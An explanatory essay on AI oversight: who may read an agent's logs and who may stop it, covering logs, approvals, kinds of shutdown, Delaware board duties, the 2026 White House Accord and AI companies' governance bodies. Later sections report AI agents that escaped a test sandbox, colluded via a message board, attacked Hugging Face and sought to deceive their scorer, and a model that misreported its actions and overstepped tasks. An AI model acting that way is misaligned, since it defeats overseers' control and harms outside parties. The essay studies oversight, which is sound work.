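# Who may read an AI system's logs, and who may shut it down

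## What AI systems record and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software to do things such as query a database, fill in a form or send a letter. Oversight of an agent in daily use depends on records of what it did and a way to stop it. Several organisations usually share the records and the ability to stop the agent, and lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about who should have which.

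Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle about 300 personal loan applications a week. For each one, the agent reads the file, asks a credit bureau for a score, compares the stated income with account statements, and proposes to grant or refuse the loan. A loan officer confirms each refusal, and the agent then sends the letter. A branch manager notices that the agent refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as the loan officers used to. These applicants may be worse risks this year, or the agent may be treating a missing payslip as an income of zero. To find out, somebody has to see what the agent did with those files, and if the payslips are the cause, somebody has to stop the agent before it sends more letters.

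### The parties and what each of them holds

The developer is the organisation that trains or supplies the model. The operator is the organisation that runs the deployed system, or its staff on duty. Here, the operator is the bank. (In European Union law, the operator is the "deployer" and the "provider" is usually the developer.) The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks, here the loan officer. The applicant sees only the letter and is not a user. The bank's board of directors is responsible for the bank's conduct, and the developer has its own board. An auditor is an outsider who checks an organisation's claims against evidence. A public authority, such as a banking supervisor, gets its powers from law. An "oversight body" is any board committee, auditor or authority that checks a system it does not run.

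In the bank's case, as in many real ones, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the agent program, called the harness, runs on the bank's. The harness sends the developer a prompt containing instructions, the text of the application and a list of available tools. The model returns text or a request to call a tool. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the cycle until the model proposes a decision. The bank can therefore record every prompt, response and tool call. The developer can record the prompts and responses, but it cannot see the officer's click or the outgoing letter unless the harness includes them in a later prompt.

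The developer's copy may not last long. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps prompts and responses from customers who build on its models so that it can look for misuse. By default it keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Some features store data until the customer deletes it. A bank that starts investigating in the sixth week may find that only its own copy is left.

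Customers with sensitive data can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. There are exceptions for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, features that must store data to work, and models for which OpenAI withdraws the option after written notice to the customer. The arrangement also makes misuse harder to spot. According to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but the company's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction alone. Its remedy, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and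 severity.

Outside tools keep records too, so whatever the agent sends to the credit bureau falls under the bureau's own retention policy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain from user to agent to tool to service, and points out that a log of the last call alone does not show who set the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, found a similar split in responsibility in the products that businesses use to build their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every use, the business cannot inspect the model, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

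### The kinds of record

A log is a time-ordered record of events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, approvals and errors. The harness usually writes it, which makes it a self-report, a record that comes from the system or organisation under examination. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) observes that no field in a log reveals an unrecorded event. If the bank's harness fails to log a refusal, the log looks the same as if the refusal had never happened.

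The harness also writes the tool-call trace, the part of the log that covers calls to other software. A good trace includes the name of the tool, the arguments the agent sent and the data that came back, but many traces leave some of this out. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database query but omits its terms and result, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The bank's trace might show that the agent asked for a credit score at 10:02, but not whose. Retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are also often missing. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way round it. Even a full trace shows only what each step did, not what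 it relied on. The bank may learn that the file contained both a blank payslip field and a postcode without learning which of them determined the decision.

Products vary in how much of this an operator or user can see. Ten of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed provided detailed action traces and visible reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

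The model's written reasoning is the text that many recent models produce before they answer. It is generated on the developer's servers, and the operator gets at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models omit it unless the programmer asks for it. Responses also carry an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness must pass back unchanged when it returns the result of a tool call. The bank could thus store the complete reasoning behind a refusal without being able to read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar practice for the GPT models, which provide a summary only on request and never the raw reasoning. The raw text would not settle the question of the payslips either, because it is another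 self-report and cannot show that the stated reasons produced the answer.

Two different systems can log a human approval. The agent's own interface can record that somebody clicked "confirm", or an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, can record that a named person approved a particular act. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent emails an attachment to a press address. The interface log holds a confirmation under the user's account, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, holds no permission that covers the email. The firm's policy required such a permission, so the email broke the policy. Neither kind of entry shows what the approver understood. If a loan officer confirms ninety refusals in an hour, the entries look the same as those for careful confirmations.

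The problem is worse if the log has no field for approvals. Suppose the bank forbids refusal letters without an officer's prior confirmation. If the log has no place to record that confirmation, compliance is what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable", meaning that nobody can establish from the log whether the agent followed the rule, even with millions more entries of the same kind.

Evaluation results come from tests, mostly run before deployment. The developer tests the model, and a careful operator also tests its own agent. The results cannot show how the system will behave on data unlike the test data. Zhao and colleagues reran their own benchmark for rules that detect agents with more privileges than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score, but its score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on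 where the test cases came from. A bank that reads only the overall figure learns little about how the system will perform on its own loans. Developers often publish no such results. Staufer and colleagues found none from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index.

A calibration record compares a system's stated confidence, or the threshold of an alarm, with what then happened. If the agent gave each of a thousand applicants a 95 per cent chance of repaying, about 950 should repay. The operator usually writes this record, because the operator learns the outcomes. In lending, the record can't show the branch manager whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the bank never finds out.

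A second writer, meaning a component or party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events, helps an auditor check whether a log is complete. A log is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Completeness is separate from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since they were made. The bank's mail gateway, which logs every outgoing letter, can serve as a second writer when the audit concerns the lending unit and a different department runs the gateway. When a public authority examines the whole bank, the gateway belongs to the audited party too, so the authority would have to turn to the credit bureau or the developer.

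### The kinds of stop

A stop is any act that halts all or part of an AI system, and a shutdown is a stop that halts the whole system. Stops differ in how much they halt and in who can carry them out.

| Stop | In the bank's case | Who can normally do it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting one run | The agent halts partway through one application | The loan officer or the bank's technical staff | All other applications continue |
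| Cutting a tool or credential | The agent can no longer send letters | The bank, or the service that issued the credential | The agent still reads files and proposes decisions |
| Suspending the service | No application goes through the agent for the time being | The bank, or the developer by blocking the bank's account | The faulty set-up, ready to restart |
| Returning to an earlier version | Last month's instructions or model take over | The bank for its harness; for the model, only if the developer still offers the old one | Any fault that the earlier version already had |
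| Withdrawal | The agent, or the model behind it, is no longer available to users | The bank or the developer, by choice or under an order | Copies that could return to service |
| Permanent retirement | The system never goes back into use | Whoever controls the remaining copies | The decisions that it has already made |

None of these acts recalls a letter or reopens a refused application, so the bank has to do that separately. Their side effects also differ. Cutting the agent's access to the mail system holds back wrong refusals while staff check the files. Suspending the service means loan officers have to handle 300 applications a week again, and if the developer withdraws the model, customers with no payslip problem lose it too.

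The narrower stops are not always available. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others, which act without a person's involvement. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or take the deployment down. These counts are based on public documents at the end of 2025, and a product may have a stop that its maker has not documented.

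### Writing, reading and stopping

The parties use their tools to exercise three powers: writing the record, reading it and stopping the system. Suppose first that the bank's lending unit has all three. It runs the harness, keeps the log and controls the switch, and its managers are accountable for the number of loans they process. A software update drops the field that showed how the agent computed income. The unit reviews its own log, finds nothing wrong and leaves the agent running. The unit can miss the gap without acting in bad faith, because the update that caused the gap also removed the evidence of it, and no one outside the unit has a record to compare.

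Suppose an outside auditor can read the agent's log but has no power to stop the agent. The auditor compares the log with the credit bureau's, finds the payslip error and reports it to the bank's risk committee, which next meets in three weeks. The agent handles another 900 applications in that time.

In the opposite case, a party can stop the system but cannot read its logs. Suppose the bank has Zero Data Retention, and an automated check sends the developer a high-severity fraud alert. The agent may be altering income figures, or the bank's fraud team may be testing it with forged payslips. The developer can block the bank's account, which would also halt every honest application, or it can wait. It can also ask the bank for the underlying files, but the bank decides whether to share them. The payslip error, which involves no misuse, might never set off an alert.

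There are four main proposals for dividing these powers. The first leaves both reading and stopping with the company that runs the system, under its board. The second brings in outside auditors with access inside the company. The third gives public authorities the legal power to read the records and order a stop. The fourth would make the records tamper-evident, so that any later change shows and whoever holds them can check them without trusting the organisation that kept them. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether the records include everything that happened, what a calibration record can prove to a board, and how much of an applicant's file or a developer's secrets each reader should see.

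## The case for leaving both powers with the company, under its board

Those who would leave the logs and the off switch with the company argue first that its staff know the system better than an outsider would. The bank's technical staff know that last month's software update changed how the agent handles payslips. They also know which credential lets it send letters, and can revoke it within minutes of finding the fault. An auditor or an official would need access to the log and somebody to explain its fields, and would probably still have to ask the same staff to act. Staff who know the system can also stop only the part that is failing. An outsider who could only shut down the whole agent might hold up 300 applications a week to prevent a dozen wrong letters.

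The company is also legally responsible for the damage. If the agent turns away creditworthy people on unlawful grounds, the applicants can sue the bank and its supervisor can penalise it. The bank also loses money while the agent is shut down, so it has reason to weigh that loss against the cost of letting the agent run. The applicants may themselves prefer to keep the logs inside the bank, because the logs contain their incomes and addresses, and each additional reader could leak them.

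A company's board already has authority over its managers. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law places a company's business under the direction of its board. The directors can order managers to switch off an agent and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses, without a new statute or a court order. Holly J. Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, argued in 2023 that directors' existing oversight obligations extend to a company's use of AI. She advised boards to give internal controls for AI the same attention they give controls on other matters, with clear reporting lines, measures of how well the AI works and regular updates.

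But the managers who keep the log may earn bonuses based on the number of loans they process, so the case for company control depends on the board being able to check the log without relying on them. Delaware law gives directors a strong right to inspect such records but a fairly weak duty to do so.

### The right to inspect and the duty to oversee

Under section 220(d) of the General Corporation Law, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which has a quick procedure for such disputes. Since the law was amended in March 2025, shareholders can normally obtain only a defined set of formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received.

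Suppose the bank is a Delaware corporation and one of its directors hears about the self-employed applicants. The director can ask for the agent's log instead of relying on a summary from the lending unit. The bank might dispute whether the statute covers raw tool-call traces, but a director with a clear reason for asking starts from a strong position. The right covers only what the bank has, so it doesn't extend to the developer's servers. The director could obtain the bank's encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but neither the director nor the bank could read it. A single director also can't stop the agent, because a board acts by majority vote.

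The duty of oversight gives directors a reason to look at the logs. It comes from a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery about Caremark, a health-care company that had pleaded guilty to a federal charge over payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable information and reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reports or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a clear warning.

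For two decades few such claims survived a motion to dismiss, when a court decides whether the alleged facts could amount to a breach. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more specific. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination in its plants over several years, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on such reports. Blue Bell pointed out that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that routine compliance by managers was not board oversight. Directors had to make their own effort to monitor a risk this central to the business, which the court called "mission critical".

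The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and managers reported on safety when they chose to. The court also treated the first crash, in October 2018, as a warning that the directors failed to pursue, because they handled it largely as a publicity problem. It let the case proceed, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

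A board that took these cases seriously would give a named committee responsibility for automated lending and put the subject on the agenda at fixed intervals. It would also specify which findings managers must report at once, and keep minutes of its discussions. If the branch manager's figures on self-employed applicants reached the committee, the directors would have to respond, but they would not have to stop the bank's agent. A decision to investigate for a month while it kept running might be a poor one, but Delaware courts seldom punish directors for poor decisions made honestly.

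Liability requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty or made no attempt to perform it. Chancellor Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Even a weak reporting system is usually enough of a defence if the directors maintained it honestly. In the SolarWinds case, attackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software and used it to enter its customers' networks. The committees responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on it in the period before the attack. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, partly because they had not alleged that the directors let the company itself break the law. An AI agent can do a great deal of harm without its operator breaking a specific statute, and in such a case directors may face little risk of liability under the duty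 of oversight. The risk is greater in lending, where the law already forbids certain grounds for refusal.

Rules about reporting systems are also difficult to apply to AI because boards tend to examine a system when they approve it, and the system may then change. Eva Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes tools that were introduced to support a decision but in practice determined it, because the people around them deferred to the output. A supplier's routine update can also change how a model behaves without triggering a new review, since the company's records still refer to the original approval. Erpenbach proposes that boards treat significant updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as events that may reopen the approval. The bank's update, which dropped the field for computed income, would be such an event. Under Delaware law, a board that never asked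 about the update would probably still have met its duty if it had some working reporting system.

Investors may come to press companies to disclose more about how their boards oversee AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that an advisory committee of investors recommended in 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, require such disclosure.

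### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). The accord creates no legal obligation, but it is the clearest official statement of the case for company control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists AI firms should police themselves and called the document morally binding.

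Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, should establish four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they act as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into or reach other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problem they reveal.
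- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, the monitoring and the detection work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, oversees the controls and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Together, the layers answer the complaint that directors hear only what managers choose to tell them, because the auditor also reports to the committee. However, the accord, as Mascellino and the other published summaries describe it, has no provision for stopping a system. Fixing a problem might mean withdrawing a model, but the signatories have not agreed who could order that, on what evidence or how soon. They have no common standard for the audits either. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, they accepted no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and will instead meet regularly to work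 out standards.

According to Crowell & Moring, those meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. A company may pause on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to pause together could get it sued. Company control therefore works best where it is practical for one company to stop alone.

The accord also doesn't apply to most organisations that use AI, because only six companies signed it. Its wording covers those "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them, so it could extend to the bank, but Crowell & Moring regard it as an open question whether others will sign.

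By early December the signatories had agreed mostly on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement of 3 December, under which the companies would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They would adopt minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The reported statement named no auditor and no committee. None of the deadlines had passed, but the accord had not yet produced any reported check on a running model.

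### The committees and trusts that exist

OpenAI has the most detailed arrangements on public record, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a large business under it. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the reorganisation in return for written commitments.

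Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can block a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors of the business decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

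The committee's right to information is less direct. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any additional safety information it gets. What he sees under the memorandum therefore depends on what management sends the board, and the memorandum does not mention logs. The company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to models, related tools and employees, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee might use that clause to obtain records of how a model behaved, although the clause is meant to support the nonprofit's work in general.

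It is also unclear whether the committee can withdraw a model that people already use. Both attorneys general describe a power to halt a release, but neither mentions withdrawal. The right to approve "actions" on safety might cover a decision to keep a model available, but a company could argue that leaving a model running is not an action. If the committee learned of a fault six weeks after launch, it might have to persuade the company to withdraw the model, or rely on the nonprofit's power to replace the company's directors.

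Critics doubted whether that last power meant much. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, thought it weak because the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but judged it a substantial improvement on the original plan and counted the power to halt a release among the main gains.

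OpenAI has since added one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, as it had promised to do within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then in government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and may attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He has openly criticized the industry, and the Foundation cited his independent voice on its safeguards as a reason for choosing him.

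Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a share of the directors, and Anthropic designed that share to grow to a majority. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major corporate decisions. They have no published right to read logs, and they cannot shut down a model themselves. They would have to work through the directors they elect, who have the ordinary powers of a Delaware board over every model, released or not. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

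Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have relied on audit committees that oversee the company's risks in general. The founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes, enough to decide who sits on the board, so they might soon replace a committee that ordered a stop against their wishes. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. At all these companies, the accord's independent committee would have a more specific role than an audit committee.

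| Body | What it may read | What it may stop | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Through its chair, what the company's board receives | The release of a model or system | No express power; its approval right may reach them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Notice of certain major decisions | Nothing directly | Only through the directors it elects |
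| Anthropic's full board | The company's books and records | Any of the company's activities | Yes |
| Audit committees at Alphabet and Meta | Reports from managers and auditors; each member also has a director's right to inspect | Only what the full board lets them stop | Through the full board |
| A board committee under the accord | Reports from internal teams and external auditors | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

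A full board has the widest formal powers of any body in the table, which supports company control. But it is also the furthest from daily operations, and its formal powers may be hard to use in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had hindered them in doing their jobs. Nobody disputed the board's legal right to remove him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Five days after his removal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who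 had voted against him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, explained the decision on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had lacked basic information. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. On several occasions, she recalled, he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge how well those processes worked. Altman disputed her recollection.

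Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two episodes that bear directly on records. In late 2022, as the board discussed three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting.

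In the first episode, the right to inspect was useful because Toner knew which document to ask for. In the second, nobody had told her and her colleagues that the test was taking place, so they had no reason to ask. The directors' best source was an employee who chose to speak. Section 220(d) gives directors access to records but doesn't require anyone to tell them when something goes wrong.

In March 2024, OpenAI's new directors published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that concerns about product safety had not caused his removal, and that his conduct had not required it. If that is right, the episode is weaker evidence about the oversight of AI systems than many people supposed. It still shows that dismissal is a weak means of control. The old directors used the strongest power they had, and staff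 and investors undid the decision within a week. They had no tested way to do something smaller, such as holding back a single feature until they had seen its approval. The restructuring that produced the 2025 commitments began with this crisis, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence for company control. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.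 A few days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

No regulator ordered any of this, and it was costly. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and that the announcement came just before its annual developer conference. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner, by then a critic of the company's governance, said that taking more time was a good decision.

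OpenAI's own tests provided the information behind the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In some of them the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The model's own report would have concealed such behaviour, so the testers must have had another account of its actions to compare it with. They were also best placed to collect that account before the model reached any customer. Supporters of company control have this sort of early knowledge in mind.

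Who decided is harder to establish. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither Beaumont nor Rai mentions the Safety and Security Committee. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a weak source because a user uploaded it to a Chinese news portal, says the committee has the final say over releases, including that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It adds that Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents. An outsider cannot tell whether the committee made the September decisions, approved them afterwards or was only told of them, and so cannot judge whether the board's oversight worked or management happened to be cautious that month.

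The stops were also relatively easy. As Beaumont describes them, one concerned training and the other a model that no customer yet had. Withdrawing a product on which thousands of businesses depend would cost more and meet more resistance, inside the company and out. In the same interview, Toner described the leading companies as locked in a race, and questioned whether a firm with a rival "breathing down their neck" would think about risk as the public would want. In her view, there is no settled science of safe development to hold such a firm to, and the companies are improvising. September 2026 was an unusually favourable time to pause, because Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown.

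Two disputes inside OpenAI are relevant to whether its committee will hear of trouble next time. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In the autumn, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

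Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter about their dismissal, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal until the week before. According to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it shared the letter's aim of keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The three have an obvious interest in their own account, and the reason for the dismissals remains in dispute. For the committee, though, the effect on those who stayed matters more than the reason. In 2022 the board learned of the India test because an employee was willing to mention it to a director. An employee who now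 fears dismissal for such a remark may keep quiet, whether or not the fear is justified.

### Repairs from within

Supporters of company control can accept most of this criticism and answer that the fault lies in how the boards were set up. The 2023 board included the chief executive it was supposed to oversee, had no safety committee with defined powers, and depended on him for information. A company can change all of that without giving anyone else the power to read its logs or shut down its system.

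An independent committee takes the decision away from people whose pay depends on the launch. The chair of OpenAI's committee does not sit on the company's board, and the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions legally protects directors who choose caution. But an independent committee can still lack expertise or time, and part-time members will depend on somebody to tell them which of the many log entries matter.

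Direct reporting lines address that dependence. If the internal safety team, the external auditor and individual employees can all report to the committee without going through the chief executive, no single manager can filter what it hears. Such a line would have brought the India test to the board routinely. The accord gives teams and auditors this kind of access, though its published summaries mention no channel for individual employees. A reporting line works only if people dare to use it, so the company would also have to protect those who do, for example by requiring the committee's consent before it dismisses a senior member of the safety staff. Outsiders working inside the company might speak more freely, depending on who pays them and who can remove them.

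Fixing stop conditions in advance helps with both delay and pressure. The bank's risk committee could set a rule that if the refusal rate for self-employed applicants rises to one and a half times its usual level in any week, the harness cuts the agent's access to the mail system and alerts the committee's chair. Nobody would then have to call a meeting or argue against the lending targets while applications pile up. The committee could also require its own approval for any restart, so that the lending unit cannot quietly switch the agent back on. It could add Erpenbach's events to the list of stop conditions and require a fresh review after any significant update. Because a threshold may turn out to be too lax, OpenAI's memorandum sensibly lets that company's committee act even where the thresholds would permit a release.

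A board that adopts such conditions can also repeal them, perhaps just when they become inconvenient. Publishing the conditions makes repeal more embarrassing, and OpenAI has promised the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to its committee's authority. The measurements behind the conditions can also be wrong. The bank's condition depends on a refusal rate that the lending unit's own harness calculates. If an update makes the harness record some refusals as withdrawn applications, the rate stays low, the agent keeps its access to the mail system, and the committee's report doesn't show the problem.

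## The case for outside auditors with access inside the company

An outside auditor could find that fault by comparing the number of refusal letters sent with the number of refusals recorded. If the mail gateway logged forty refusal letters in a week and the harness recorded thirty refusals, ten applicants received a refusal that the committee never heard about. The committee could ask for the same comparison, but its members meet once a month and work from papers sent by managers, which would give them no reason to ask. Supporters of outside audit conclude that someone not employed by the managers must read the underlying records and be free to report the findings.

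The case for outside auditors holds even when a company's managers are honest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of it about his own company in September 2026. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. The people who write such reports leave out whatever seems unimportant to them at the time, and a director who sees only the report can't judge whether they were right to omit it.

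An auditor can also make a good record believable. If the bank tells self-employed applicants that its agent treats them fairly, they have only the bank's word for it, even when the claim is true. An auditor who works with several companies can also see patterns that none of their boards could. In May 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a report on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

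### The Hugging Face incident

The fullest test of outside investigation so far came two months later. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It applied fewer safeguards than it does to its products, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the problems turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these problems found ways to reach one another and the internet, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

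| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team sees some of this, but its significance is not clear to the leaders who handle a related security incident on 5 July |
| 8 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests, and agents set up a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
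| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The source is still unknown |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems | OpenAI starts to investigate and to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face |
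| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public learns the source |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained control of a research cluster. The late May entry matters most for the argument about boards because somebody in the company had seen the early signs, yet the people in charge of the response in July still did not understand what they were dealing with.

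The Decoder reported at the time that, according to the first public account, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people generally assumed at first that only one or two agents had taken part.

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It relies mainly on a copy of the messages and files that the agents had posted on their main message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and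 full, unsummarised reasoning.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found a different motive. The agents had used a shortcut to find the correct answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the scorer, the program that graded them, would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or alter the evidence, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating.

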